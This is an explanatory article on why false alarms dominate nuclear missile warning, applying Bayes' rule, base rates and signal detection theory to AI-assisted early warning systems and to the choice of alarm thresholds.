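# Base rates and false alarms in AI-driven strategic threat warning

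## What strategic threat warning is and how its errors are counted

Strategic threat warning is any process that tells leaders that a major attack is under way, or that an adversary is preparing one. In the 1950s, the United States and Canada built an early warning system of 57 radar stations around the Arctic Circle to detect Soviet bombers. The Soviet Union soon had missiles that could reach America in under thirty minutes, which those radars could not detect. The US Air Force completed a new radar network in 1961 and launched infrared satellites in the 1970s (Cortino and Murphy, 2026, *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*). Computers have handled the data almost from the start, so the question of how far a leader should believe a machine's alarm is an old one, but it matters more now that governments are adding artificial intelligence (AI).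 The answer depends partly on how good the machine is and partly on how rarely anyone attacks, which engineers cannot change.

### Attack warning and intelligence warning

Attack warning starts once weapons are in flight. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, radars pick up the missile some minutes later, and within about half an hour everyone knows whether the alarm was true. Intelligence warning comes earlier and rests on signs of preparation, such as troops leaving barracks or submarines putting to sea in unusual numbers. It can give days of notice instead of minutes, but its errors are harder to count, because if the feared attack never comes, the analysts may have been wrong or the adversary may have changed its mind.

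In American military vocabulary, "strategic warning" can mean two different things, which may confuse newcomers. A 2011 rulebook from US Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which is responsible for US nuclear forces, defines it as notice that hostilities "may be imminent", probably from intelligence sources (Hayes, 2026, *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*). Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, instead apply the phrase to the satellites and radars that detect missiles, which military writers often call "tactical warning". The plainer terms "intelligence warning" for the first meaning and "attack warning" for the second avoid this confusion.

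### One alarm, from satellite to president

The best public account of the American warning chain is still *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), in which two US senators described the chain step by step after a run of false alerts. The equipment has changed since then, but the basic steps seem to be the same. A launch from that year shows how the chain works. In mid-March 1980, the Soviet Union fired four submarine-launched missiles from near the Kuril Islands, north of Japan, as a training exercise.

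This kind of alarm starts when infrared satellites detect the heat of a missile's exhaust. The system then compares the exhaust with signatures recorded from earlier Soviet launches. Many other things look similar in infrared, and the STRATCOM rulebook lists aurora, solar glare and interference among the background noise. The rulebook divides warning into three jobs. Detection means picking a missile out of that noise, discrimination means determining whether the missile threatens anything that matters, and notification means passing the result to the command centres. According to the rulebook, operators can adjust how often anomalous reports occur, but the potential for them "can never be eliminated".

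When the processed data crosses a preset level, the system generates an alert automatically. Ground radars should then find the missile itself a few minutes later. This is dual phenomenology, the rule that two sensors working on different physical principles must agree before anyone treats an attack as confirmed. The Congressional Research Service still describes the US system in those terms. Saltini and colleagues go further, writing that an alert itself requires two independent sensor systems. That can be true only of the higher levels of alert, because in Hart and Goldwater's account, ambiguous data from the satellites alone was enough for the duty officers to start conferring.

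That conversation is formally called the Missile Display Conference. The National Military Command Center in the Pentagon opens it with the other command posts. Meanwhile, the command director at NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that assesses attacks on North America, queries sensor sites around the world and reports whether the launch is a threat. *Defensive Watch*, a 1985 article in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes this procedure as routine for foreign launches.

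Most alarms go no further, but the one in March 1980 did. William Odom, military assistant to the president's national security adviser, explained why the next day in a memo, *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980). Launches from the Kurils were not unusual, he wrote, but the "fan" of one missile, the area where it might come down, took in Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. NORAD and the Pentagon centre therefore convened a Threat Assessment Conference. This second call adds senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and participants can order early steps to help forces survive, such as preparing an airborne command post for take-off.

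If the threat persists, a Missile Attack Conference follows, and this is where the president comes in. Nobody had ever convened one when Hart and Goldwater reported in October 1980, so the Kuril alarm stopped one step short. Accounts differ on how automatic that last step is:

- The senators wrote that the conference brings in all senior personnel, including the president.
- A history from the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, has the most senior participant deciding whether the situation needs the president at all.
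- In a White House notification table, also in the National Security Archive's collection, a NORAD assessment of "medium" or "high" turns a Threat Assessment Conference into a Missile Attack Conference immediately.

The 2011 rulebook uses other names, the National Event Conference and the National Threat Conference, which look like successors to the older calls.

A president who joins the call hears advice from the Secretary of Defense, the Chairman and the military commanders. According to the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear matters, the briefing covers what nuclear weapons could achieve and the diplomatic, strategic, operational and legal implications of using them. By then, the original heat reading has become a short assessment, perhaps a single word such as "high". The president has almost no way to check it and very little time, because a land-based missile takes about 30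 minutes from launch to impact and a submarine-launched one can take less.

### Where AI comes in

Whether AI is already part of this chain depends a good deal on what counts as AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop where 30 policy specialists broadly agreed that AI is already in use, mainly in early warning and signal processing. They counted "classic" AI, which is software that follows rules written by programmers. The United States uses such software to combine data from several command centres for early warning. According to the summary, the military is likely exploring machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, but it is unclear whether there is any interest in generative AI, the technology behind chatbots.

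A few months later, Shanahan (2025), a retired US Air Force general, seemed to contradict this in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, where he found no evidence that any nuclear state intends to build AI directly into its nuclear command systems. The most likely explanation is that he does not count the old rule-based software as AI. He also called it "all but certain" that AI will enter nuclear command indirectly, through intelligence and other neighbouring systems.

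*Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes today's early-warning systems as semi-automated at the sensor end, with people still interpreting the results. Machine learning could take over more of the classification. In 2024 the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile, in order to reduce false tracks. Agahi also suggests using AI to match infrared signatures against a library of known missiles and to detect faulty sensors. There is no public evidence that these uses are in operation.

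Data fusion, the merging of many feeds into one picture, is further along. Saltini and colleagues list automated threat-assessment algorithms among the technologies that already serve the US attack-warning system. The Pentagon now wants a much more ambitious system. In its call for proposals, *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* (2026), the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, asks for AI that can combine satellite imagery, radar, live video and classified intelligence reports. Results should appear within five seconds of the data's arrival, preferably within two. The output would include "confidence-scored alerts", which could go to an analyst, to a person who only supervises, or straight into an automated workflow. Companies had until 24 September 2026 to respond, so the system is still a plan. Industry is moving in the same direction. *Pentagon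 looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (Peck, 2026) reports two new partnerships between defence contractors and AI firms on missile defence.

Chatbots seem to have come into use first in intelligence work, where analysts summarise what they have read. nuclear-news' *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (2026), a repost of a CNN story, describes US forces preparing to board a Chinese ship because a chatbot had misidentified its cargo. In GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* (August 2026), STRATCOM's commander, Admiral Richard Correll, argues that AI can flag signs of change long before a human analyst would. He also says that the United States is "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technologies to use.

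The last stage is recommendation. Command centres already have software that sets out options and their consequences for leaders who are short of time. Saltini and colleagues stress that none of it makes launch decisions, but they expect AI to do more of this work and think it "highly likely" that the integration of cutting-edge AI has already begun. Their evidence is thin, because the projects they cite, by OpenAI and Anthropic with the US government's nuclear weapons agency and its laboratories, tested models on research tasks and assessed their risks, which is far removed from warning work. Much of the subject is classified, and they acknowledge that they inferred part of their account. The Nuclear Threat Initiative is equally confident in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) that AI is entering intelligence analysis and decision support, but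 it gives few specifics about warning. On the public record, rule-based software is used in attack warning and chatbots are used in intelligence reporting, while machine learning for missile warning is still in development or at the proposal stage.

### The four outcomes and the rates that come from them

A decision about whether to raise an alarm has four possible outcomes, whether it comes from a rule, a neural network or an officer. *The Threat Detection System That Cried Wolf* (Cazares, 2017) illustrates them with an imaginary scanner that checks air cargo for explosives. The scanner examines 10,100 items, 100 of which contain a real threat.

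| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| **Threat present** | 90 hits | 10 misses |
| **No threat** | 500 false alarms | 9,500 correct silences |

The hit rate is the share of real threats that set off an alarm, here 90 out of 100, or 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that set one off, here 500 out of 10,000, or 5%. The base rate is the share of all items that are real threats, here 100 out of 10,100, or about 1%. The positive predictive value is the share of alarms set off by real threats, here 90 out of 590, or about 15%.

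These figures all describe the same scanner on the same day, so its developer can truthfully advertise that it catches 90% of bombs and wrongly stops only 5% of harmless cargo, even though the person who opens the boxes it stops finds nothing in 85 of every 100.

Developers have a decent reason for quoting the hit rate and the false-alarm rate. Each comes from a single row of the table, so neither depends on how many threats the testers happened to include. Suppose they had used 5,000 threats and 5,000 harmless items. The same scanner would still have a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate, but it would produce 4,500 hits and 250 false alarms, and 95% of its alarms would be true. Positive predictive value therefore belongs to the machine and its surroundings together, and a figure from the test range does not carry over to the field. (Bayes' rule gives the exact relation.)

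Operators need the positive predictive value because they have only the alarm to go on and must work out whether the threat is real. If nearly every alarm turns out to be false, they may start ignoring them. Cazares cites a US warship off Bahrain in 1987 on which someone had switched off the audible alarm because its beeping bothered him. An Iraqi jet attacked the ship and killed 37 sailors.

Accuracy, the share of all cases a system gets right, is misleading here. The scanner is right about 95% of the time, but a device that never raised an alarm would be right 99% of the time.

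Applying the table to missiles instead of cargo takes some care. Cargo arrives in separate items, but a satellite monitors continuously, so there is no natural way to count the times it correctly raised no alarm. Cazares warns about this and notes that engineers often count false alarms per hour or per day instead, a count that many of them confusingly call the "false alarm rate". The simplest fix is to choose a unit, such as one judgement a day, and treat every day without an attack as a case.

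Whether an alarm counts as an error also depends on the event it is meant to detect. In March 1980, satellites and radars correctly detected missile launches, as four missiles had flown, but the episode was a false alarm as a warning of attack on North America. Launches are fairly common, so engineers can measure how well a sensor detects them. Attacks are too rare for that, so a hit rate for launches is at best a stand-in for the hit rate for attacks, which a president would want to know.

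The same caution applies to the confidence scores the Pentagon has asked for. If half the examples in the software's training data were attacks, a score of 95% on an alert reflects that base rate, unless the developers have corrected it for the real one. A hurried reader will probably mistake an uncorrected score for a positive predictive value.

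## How the rarity of attack limits what an alarm can prove

Bayes' rule links a system's error rates and the base rate to the chance that a given alarm is true. It is easiest to use with odds, so that a chance of 1 in 5 becomes odds of 1 to 4. In the form that Matthews (2025) gives, the rule is a single multiplication:

odds of attack after the alarm = odds of attack before the alarm × likelihood ratio

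The likelihood ratio is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. It measures how many times more likely an alarm is during an attack than without one. The odds of an attack before the alarm come from the base rate, and statisticians call the corresponding probability the prior.

### A very good system on a quiet day

Suppose, purely for illustration, that a warning system makes one judgement a day. The chance of a real attack is 1 in 365,000 per day, or about one attack in a thousand years. The hit rate is 99% and the false-alarm rate is 1 in 10,000 per day.

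The likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.0001, which is 9,900. The system gives a false alarm about once in 27 years, so an officer could serve a career without seeing one. Yet an alarm raises the odds of attack only from 1:364,999 to about 1:37, which is a probability of 2.6%. Counting alarms gives the same answer. Over a thousand years, the system would almost certainly catch the one real attack, but it would also raise 36 or 37 false alarms.

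The alarm is still strong evidence, because it raises the chance of attack from 1 in 365,000 to about 1 in 38. That is enough to justify waking people up and checking the other sensors, but far from enough to justify firing missiles.

A better hit rate would hardly help, since even a perfect one would only raise the likelihood ratio from 9,900 to 10,000. Engineers would instead have to cut false alarms to about one in 1,000 years to make an alarm as likely true as false, and to about one in 9,000 years to make it 90% likely to be true. Nobody could run the system long enough to confirm such a rate. Simulations can supply more cases, but only of the harmless events that their designers thought of.

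If the chance of attack rises to 1 in 1,000 per day, as in an acute crisis, an alarm from the same system is true about 91% of the time.

| Chance of attack per day (illustration) | Odds of attack after an alarm | Chance that the alarm is true |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 365,000 | about 1 to 37 | 2.6% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 to 10 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 10 to 1 | 91% |

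As a rule of thumb, an alarm is more likely true than false only if real attacks come more often than false alarms.

### The premises of the base-rate argument

The argument that a warning of attack is probably false rests on three premises:

1. Attacks have a base rate that someone can at least roughly know, and it is very low.
2. False alarms come much more often than attacks.
3. An alarm is equally good evidence whatever the prior, so that one can simply multiply the two.

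The second premise is the safest. The US warning system produced several serious false alarms within a few years around 1980, while nobody has ever launched a nuclear attack on the United States. Modern systems may well be more reliable, but they would have to be many times more reliable to overturn the premise. The first and third premises need more support.

The attack rate and the false-alarm rate can use any unit of time, as long as both use the same one. If the illustrative system made a judgement every hour instead of every day, with as many attacks and false alarms per year as before, the chances of an attack and of a false alarm per judgement would both shrink by a factor of 24, and an alarm would still be true 2.6% of the time. Mixing units causes a serious error. One attack in a thousand years is a chance of 1 in 1,000 per year, and anyone who compares that yearly figure with the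 daily false-alarm rate will conclude that an alarm on a quiet day is 91% likely to be true, which is the figure for an acute crisis. The mistake is easy to make because published estimates of the chance of war nearly always cover a year or a decade.

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) gives a formula for converting probabilities between periods. If events arrive at a constant rate λ, the chance of at least one in a period t is 1 − exp(−λt). A rate of 0.01 per year gives a chance of about 1% in a year and 63% in a century. The main weakness is the assumption of a constant rate, since the danger of war changes with politics.

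### Whether an event that has never happened has a base rate

No country has ever suffered a nuclear missile attack. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Anticipating Rare Events of Major Significance* (2022), the engineer Alon Orlitsky argued that this makes prediction impossible. Statisticians can handle rare events that belong to a large group, such as unusual words in a text or terrorist attacks across thousands of cities, because they can learn about the unseen events from the ones they have seen. Nuclear war in a given year either happens or does not, and there is no such group to learn from.

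The cryptographer Martin Hellman thinks one can still set bounds on the yearly risk that nuclear deterrence fails. In Hellman and Cerf (2021), *An existential discussion*, he rules out 10% a year as too high, since the world has come through some 60 years of deterrence without a nuclear war. He rules out 0.1% a year as too low, because it would mean deterrence could last about a thousand years, through roughly ten crises on the scale of the 1962 Cuban crisis, before it failed. That leaves about 1% a year, give or take a factor of ten. His co-author, the internet pioneer Vinton Cerf, prefers to avoid numbers, partly because people can twist them to support whatever they like.

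Hellman's upper bound is much firmer than his lower one. In a separate chapter on risk assessment, he compares the years of deterrence to a coin that has come up tails 66 times in a row. If the chance of war were 10% a year, the probability of 66 years without war would be about 1 in 1,000. At 1% a year it would be about 52%, and at 0.1% about 94%. The quiet years are strong evidence against 10%, but they favour 0.1% over 1% by less than two to one. Hellman's case against 0.1% rests on his interpretation of the near misses, which others interpret differently.

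Cerf's position is reasonable for a citizen deciding whether to worry, but it does not help a warning officer, who has to decide how far to believe an alarm and so relies on some prior, even if it is unwritten. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack*, a paper on US warning systems, treats probability as a degree of belief, so even an unprecedented event can have one. The paper acknowledges, however, that thin evidence makes the figures "fuzzy".

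In the illustration, most alarms are false as long as attacks come less often than about once in 27 years. At that rate, there would have been roughly a 9% chance of 66 years without an attack, so the record alone makes it likely, but not certain, that most alarms are false.

### Which past events to count

Even people who accept that there is a base rate have to choose what to count. The same event belongs to many classes, and its probability changes with the class. This is called the reference-class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that versions of it arise for other views of probability, including probability as degree of belief, and not only for the frequency view, with which it is usually associated.

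The narrowest class is nuclear wars. There has been one in the 72 years to 2017, the Second World War, which gives a rate of 1 in 72 per year. Baum and colleagues give four reasons to distrust that figure:

- In 1945 only one country had the bomb, so nobody could retaliate.
- The danger in any year depends on that year's politics.
- Several near misses could have gone the other way.
- A large enough war would have left few people to do the counting, so survivors will always find a reassuring record.

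*Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* uses the Correlates of War data, a catalogue of past wars. The catalogue has many cases, but nearly all are wars between states that could not have destroyed each other within hours.

Near misses lie in between, and an estimate based on them can depend on how one classifies a single incident. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, estimated the chance that a false alarm or accident would have caused a nuclear war during the Cold War. He weighted each incident by how easily someone might have mistaken it for an attack, reached a total of about 100 units of risk, and counted one actual mistake, the Soviet false alarm of 1983. His estimate was 34.9%, or 14.6% without that incident. Yet the officer on duty in 1983 reported the alarm as false, and Lundgren counts it as a mistake only because, in his reading, Soviet procedures required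 the officer to pass it on as real. Someone who thinks the officer was doing his job could defensibly count no mistakes.

Machine learning only partly eases the reference class problem. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that making many predictions at once helps, because they can be checked against outcomes together, but that statistics alone cannot solve the problem for an individual case. This kind of checking works for missile launches but not for a nuclear attack on a particular morning.

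### Building an estimate from incidents

Instead of choosing one class, analysts can break the path to war into steps and count the steps that have happened. Baum and colleagues, working at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, have the broadest model of this kind. They divide nuclear war into two branches and add them:

rate of nuclear war = (rate of threatening events × chance that one provokes a deliberate first strike) + (rate of false beliefs of being under attack × chance that one provokes a "retaliation")

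The first branch covers six scenarios, in which a direct war, a proxy war or a crisis without war escalates either on purpose or by accident. The second branch has eight. Four begin with a real nuclear explosion that is not an act of war, such as a terrorist bomb or an accident. The other four are false alarms caused by a military exercise, a harmless non-military event, human error or a technical fault.

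If Russia fires missiles at America because of its own false alarm, the attack an American warning officer sees is real. The base rate of attack on a country therefore includes attacks its adversary launches because of false alarms.

Baum and colleagues list 60 historical incidents under these scenarios but decline to calculate a total, which leaves the officer without a number. Their caution seems right, because a total would require knowing how close each incident came to war, and specialists disagree about that. Some think that many came very close, while others think that none has since 1945.

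Hellman estimated the annual risk of full-scale war from a crisis like the one over Cuba by multiplying four terms, which Baum and colleagues later reproduced. An initiating event happens 0.06 times a year, a third of these become major crises, between 10% and 50% of those crises lead to the use of a nuclear weapon, and between 10% and 50% of those uses become full-scale war. That gives a risk of between 0.02% and 0.5% a year. The first two terms are based on only three historical events, and the last two are guesses.

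In *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) model how a false alarm between the United States and Russia could rise through the three levels of conference to a decision to launch. Some of those steps have never happened, so their probabilities have to be estimated without past cases. For an event that has had n chances to occur and never has, they first assume that every probability between 0 and 1 is equally likely, then update on the n non-events, which gives an average estimate of 1/(n + 2).

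This is standard practice, but with very few cases it produces startling inputs. They found one false alarm that reached national leaders in calm times, so the average chance that leaders would fire on such an alarm comes to a third. They found none during a crisis, so the average chance in a crisis comes to a half. They acknowledge that some inputs of this kind are probably too high, and that they left out many ways the system could fail.

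Their median estimate is a 0.9% chance per year of a war that starts by mistake, with a mean of 2% and a 90% range from 0.02% to 7%. About half of the mean risk occurs during crises, although they assume the two countries spend less than 0.2% of the time in one. A crisis day is therefore several hundred times as dangerous as a calm one.

### Asking experts

The alternative is to ask people. *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 110 nuclear experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in forecasting tournaments, on the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median estimate was 5% among the experts, 1% among the superforecasters and 10% among a sample of the American public. The experts disagreed widely, with the middle half of their answers running from 1%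 to 18.5%.

In 2005 the office of Senator Richard Lugar asked 79 specialists to estimate the chance of a nuclear attack anywhere in the world within ten years, and their answers ranged from 0 to 100%. Scouras, in *Framing the Questions*, points out that most of them must have been wrong, whatever the true figure was. He also noticed that individuals tend to estimate either 1% or 50%, which suggests that intuition about such probabilities is quite coarse.

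The next table puts some of these estimates into the illustration, leaving the hit rate and false-alarm rate as they were.

| Estimate | Chance per year | Chance that an alarm is true (illustration) |
|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | 0.05% | 1% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | 0.24% | 6% |
| Barrett and colleagues, median | 0.9% | 20% |
| Hellman and Cerf, Hellman's estimate | 1% | 21% |
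| Lundgren, Cold War average | 1.3% | 26% |

The estimates concern different events, and most are broader than an attack on one particular country, so the last column is probably too high for a quiet day. Even at these values, an alarm is more likely false than true in every row. The estimates differ on whether a leader should put the chance that an alarm is real at 1 in 100 or 1 in 4, and those odds would surely feel different to a leader facing one.

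### The objection from context

The main objection to the base-rate argument is that all these figures are averages over calm and crisis, whereas a competent officer judges an alarm by the situation at the time. Doctors also take circumstances into account. As Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* explains, a patient with a rash and a high fever should be compared with other people who have those symptoms, among whom the suspected disease is much more common than in the general public.

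Warning organisations have long worked this way. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, which revisits Pearl Harbor, models an analyst who keeps updating the chances of various scenarios as signals arrive and then decides whether to alert a superior. At NORAD the practice was close to a formal rule, with strategic intelligence working much like a prior. The *Appendix and Supplement* to Barrett, Baum and Hostetler's 2013 study quotes the nuclear analyst Bruce Blair, according to whom NORAD gave equal weight to satellites, ground radars and strategic intelligence, and any two of the three were enough for a high-confidence assessment.

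In a crisis, the prior probability of attack can rise far enough to make an alarm believable. President Kennedy put the chance that the Soviets would go to war over Cuba at between one in three and even, while his adviser McGeorge Bundy later put the chance of nuclear war at up to 1 in 100. Spread over the thirteen days of the crisis, Bundy's figure comes to about 1 in 1,300 per day. In the illustration, even that lower figure would make an alarm true 88% of the time, and Kennedy's would make it true more than 99% of the time. The base-rate argument is therefore strongest against alarms that come outside a crisis, which are not the ones a leader is most likely to act on.

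The third premise, that an alarm is equally good evidence at all times, is probably false. Baum and colleagues note that armed forces hold more exercises when tension is high, and exercises can look like preparations for attack. Other causes of false alarms, such as a faulty chip or a scientific rocket, are about as likely on any day. The rules for believing an alarm also become looser in a crisis. According to Barrett and colleagues, a single type of sensor could then be enough for a high-confidence warning, and NORAD was prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it. A breakdown that would be treated as a routine fault in calm times could therefore count as evidence of attack.

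In the illustration, suppose that the crisis raises the false-alarm rate tenfold, to 1 in 1,000 per day. The likelihood ratio falls to 990, and the probability that an alarm is true falls from 91% to about 50%. A hundredfold rise would reduce it to 9%. Nobody seems to have published a measurement of how much the rate rises in a crisis, so people outside these organisations can't say which figure is closer to the truth.

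If tension has raised the officer's prior odds of attack and also lowered the threshold for an alarm, the alarm is partly a product of the tension. Multiplying the raised odds by the peacetime likelihood ratio would then count the tension twice.

Finally, the crisis prior is also a guess, and it is the one experts disagree about most. In *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025) gave 36 experts short descriptions of imaginary crises, each beginning with 25 deaths, and asked how likely each step of escalation was. For one crisis with China, the estimates of all-out nuclear war differed by twenty orders of magnitude. Some of that spread is an artefact, since two extremely small probabilities differ little in practice, but the spread remained very large when Kwong and colleagues set the extreme answers aside. The experts' estimates were also unrelated to their fields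 of expertise.

A mistake of that sort does more harm in a crisis. Suppose an officer overestimates the chance of attack by a factor of ten. On a quiet day in the illustration, this raises the apparent chance that an alarm is true from 2.6% to 21%, and the sensible response is still to wait and check. In a crisis, if the true chance of attack is 1 in 10,000 per day and the officer believes it is 1 in 1,000, an alarm with a 50% chance of being true appears to have a 91% chance. Forces are already on alert by then, and leaders are more ready to believe the worst.

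### Base-rate neglect

Psychologists have found that people often give the base rate too little weight, or none, a tendency known as base-rate neglect. In the classic demonstration, a disease affects one person in 1,000, and a test never misses it but gives a false positive for 1% of healthy people. The likelihood ratio is 100, so a positive result raises the chance of illness from 0.1% to about 9%, but the test's accuracy tempts people to give a much higher figure. Someone who made the same error with the illustrative warning system, ignoring the base rate and in effect starting from even odds, would think the alarm 99.99% certain when it was 2.6% likely to be true.

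Researchers have replicated base-rate neglect many times, but Stengard, Juslin and colleagues (2022), in *On the generality and cognitive basis of base-rate neglect*, point out that almost all the evidence comes from problems with extreme values (very low base rates, high hit rates and low false-alarm rates). They question whether the neglect is a general feature of human reasoning. Strategic warning with an accurate sensor has the same extreme values, because attacks are rare, so this limitation gives little reason to expect less neglect there.

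A better reason for caution is that people can also err in the other direction. Howe, Perfors and colleagues (2022), in *Base rate neglect and conservatism in probabilistic reasoning*, note that earlier research found people underweighting both the prior and the new evidence, by amounts that vary with the person and the situation. An officer who underweights the prior will believe a false alarm on a quiet day, while one who underweights the evidence may dismiss a true alarm in a crisis. In the illustration, treating the likelihood ratio as 100 instead of 9,900 lowers the probability that the alarm is real from 91% to 9%. Participants in laboratory puzzles are also given the base rate, whereas a warning officer has to choose one from estimates that differ by orders of magnitude.

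## Where to set the alarm threshold

A warning system's hit rate and false-alarm rate depend partly on where people set its alarm threshold. A sensor's readings vary in strength, and the threshold is how strong a reading must be to raise an alarm. Lowering it catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms, a tradeoff that signal detection theory describes mathematically.

Signal detection theory came out of the Second World War, when the military used radar to look for aircraft (McClelland, 2011, *Use of Signal Detection Theory as a Tool for Enhancing Performance*). According to Acoustics Today (2021), researchers at the University of Michigan's Electronic Defense Group developed it in the 1950s. Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote the mathematics of an ideal detector, and their colleague Spike Tanner applied it to human senses. Doctors, weather forecasters and developers of machine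 learning now use the same ideas.

### Two overlapping curves

Suppose a warning system reduces each day's data to a single number, the strength of the evidence for an attack. Harmless days mostly produce low numbers, but solar glare or a scientific rocket occasionally produces a high one. Real attacks would mostly produce high numbers, with an occasional low one. On a graph, the two sets of numbers form overlapping curves, and the threshold is a vertical line through them. The hit rate is the share of the attack curve to the right of the line, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the harmless curve to the right of it.

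Discriminability, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. If both are normal (bell-shaped) curves of the same width, then

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the centre of a normal curve. For the illustrative system, with its 99% hit rate and its false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 per day, this gives 2.33 + 3.72, or about 6.05. That is extremely good. McClelland describes a drug test with a 95% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate as extraordinary, and its d′ is only about 3.3.

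Moving the threshold changes the hit rate and the false-alarm rate but not d′. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of two people in a memory test. One recognises 84% of the faces seen earlier and mistakes 16% of the new ones for old, while the other scores 98% and 50%. The second person has lower simple accuracy, but both have a d′ of 2 and differ only in how readily they say yes.

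A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. A better sensor has a higher curve, and each threshold corresponds to one point on it. Machine learning developers often summarise the curve by the area under it, which is the chance that a randomly chosen attack would produce a stronger reading than a randomly chosen harmless day. This summary is nearly useless for rare attacks, because when almost every day is harmless, only the far left edge of the curve matters, where false alarms are very rare. The illustrative system has an area of 0.99999, and a much better system would also round to 1.

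### Deriving the best threshold

The best threshold depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let F be the cost of responding when there is no attack, and M the cost of failing to respond to a real one. Both are measured relative to the correct choice, so M covers only the harm that a response would have prevented. If a reading leaves a probability p of attack, then

- responding has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F
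- not responding has an expected cost of p × M

Responding is therefore better when p ÷ (1 − p), the odds of attack after the reading, exceeds F ÷ M. By Bayes' rule, those odds are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the reading. Rearranging gives the rule for when to act:

likelihood ratio of the reading > odds against attack × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) credits this formula to a 1954 paper by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. The threshold rises when attacks are rarer or false alarms do more harm, and falls when missed attacks do more harm.

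The likelihood ratio of a single reading is the height of the attack curve at that point divided by the height of the harmless curve. The likelihood ratio of an alarm instead averages over every reading above the threshold. In the illustration, an alarm has a likelihood ratio of 9,900, but a reading that only just crosses the threshold has a ratio of about 67. Most real attacks would produce readings well above the threshold, so a borderline reading is much weaker evidence than a typical alarm. The chance of attack after a borderline reading is about 1 in 5,400, compared with 1 in 38 for alarms in general. A president who hears only that the system has raised an alarm doesn't know how far the reading was above the threshold.

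The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how much worse a miss must be than a false alarm for a given threshold to be the best one. With odds of 364,999 to 1 against attack, a threshold at a likelihood ratio of 67 is best only if a miss is about 5,400 times as bad as a false alarm. A real system's threshold implies a ratio like this even if its designers never discussed it.

### What a better sensor changes

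Suppose engineers raise the illustrative system's d′ from 6.05 to 7. The result depends on what they do with the threshold.

| System (illustration) | False alarms | Hit rate | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| d′ of 6.05 | one in 27 years | 99% | 2.6% |
| d′ of 7, same false-alarm rate | one in 27 years | 99.95% | 2.7% |
| d′ of 7, best threshold for the same costs | one in 133 years | 99.8% | 12% |
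| d′ of 7, same hit rate | one in 1,850 years | 99% | 65% |

If designers improve the sensor but keep the false-alarm rate the same, the only gain is in catching attacks, which the system nearly always did already, and an alarm is hardly more believable than before. If they keep the hit rate the same instead, an alarm becomes more likely true than false. A better sensor therefore reduces false alarms only if someone moves the threshold for that purpose. A designer who follows the formula and weighs misses against false alarms as before will use part of the improvement to reduce misses, leaving an alarm with a 12% chance of being true.

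Swets and colleagues describe the same choice in medicine. In one experiment, general radiologists read mammograms with and without a computer aid that estimated the probability of cancer. At a false-alarm rate of 20%, the aid raised their hit rate from 67% to 80%. They could instead have kept the hit rate at 67% and cut the false-alarm rate from 20% to 8%. Among 1,000 patients at a referral hospital, the aid could be used to find 42 more cancers or to avoid 82 false alarms. A claim that new AI software makes missile warning "more accurate" likewise leaves open whether the software will be used to detect more attacks or to reduce false alarms.

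### Different responses need different thresholds

The harm from a false alarm depends on the response. An analyst woken needlessly loses an hour's sleep. Dispersing bombers uses fuel, risks accidents and may alarm the adversary, and launching missiles by mistake could start a nuclear war. The next table lists a separate threshold for each response, using the original d′ of 6.05. The cost ratios are invented, like the rest of the illustration.

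| Response | Cost of a miss compared with a false alarm | Likelihood ratio needed | False alarms | Hit rate | Chance that an alarm is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake an analyst | 100,000 times as high | about 4 | one in 4.5 years | 99.8% | 0.5% |
| Disperse bombers | 1,000 times as high | 365 | one in 86 years | 98% | 8% |
| Launch missiles | equal | 365,000 | one in 20,000 years | 82% | 94% |

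An alarm that is false 199 times out of 200 is a good enough reason to wake someone, but a threshold that produces such alarms would be indefensible for launching. The stricter launch threshold would be a poor one for waking people because it would miss almost a fifth of real attacks.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) formalizes this idea for doctors by setting two thresholds on the probability of disease. The doctor does nothing below the lower threshold, orders another test between the two, and treats the patient at once above the higher one. The American sequence of conferences works similarly, with a higher threshold for each successive conference. The middle range is useful only while there is still time for another test.

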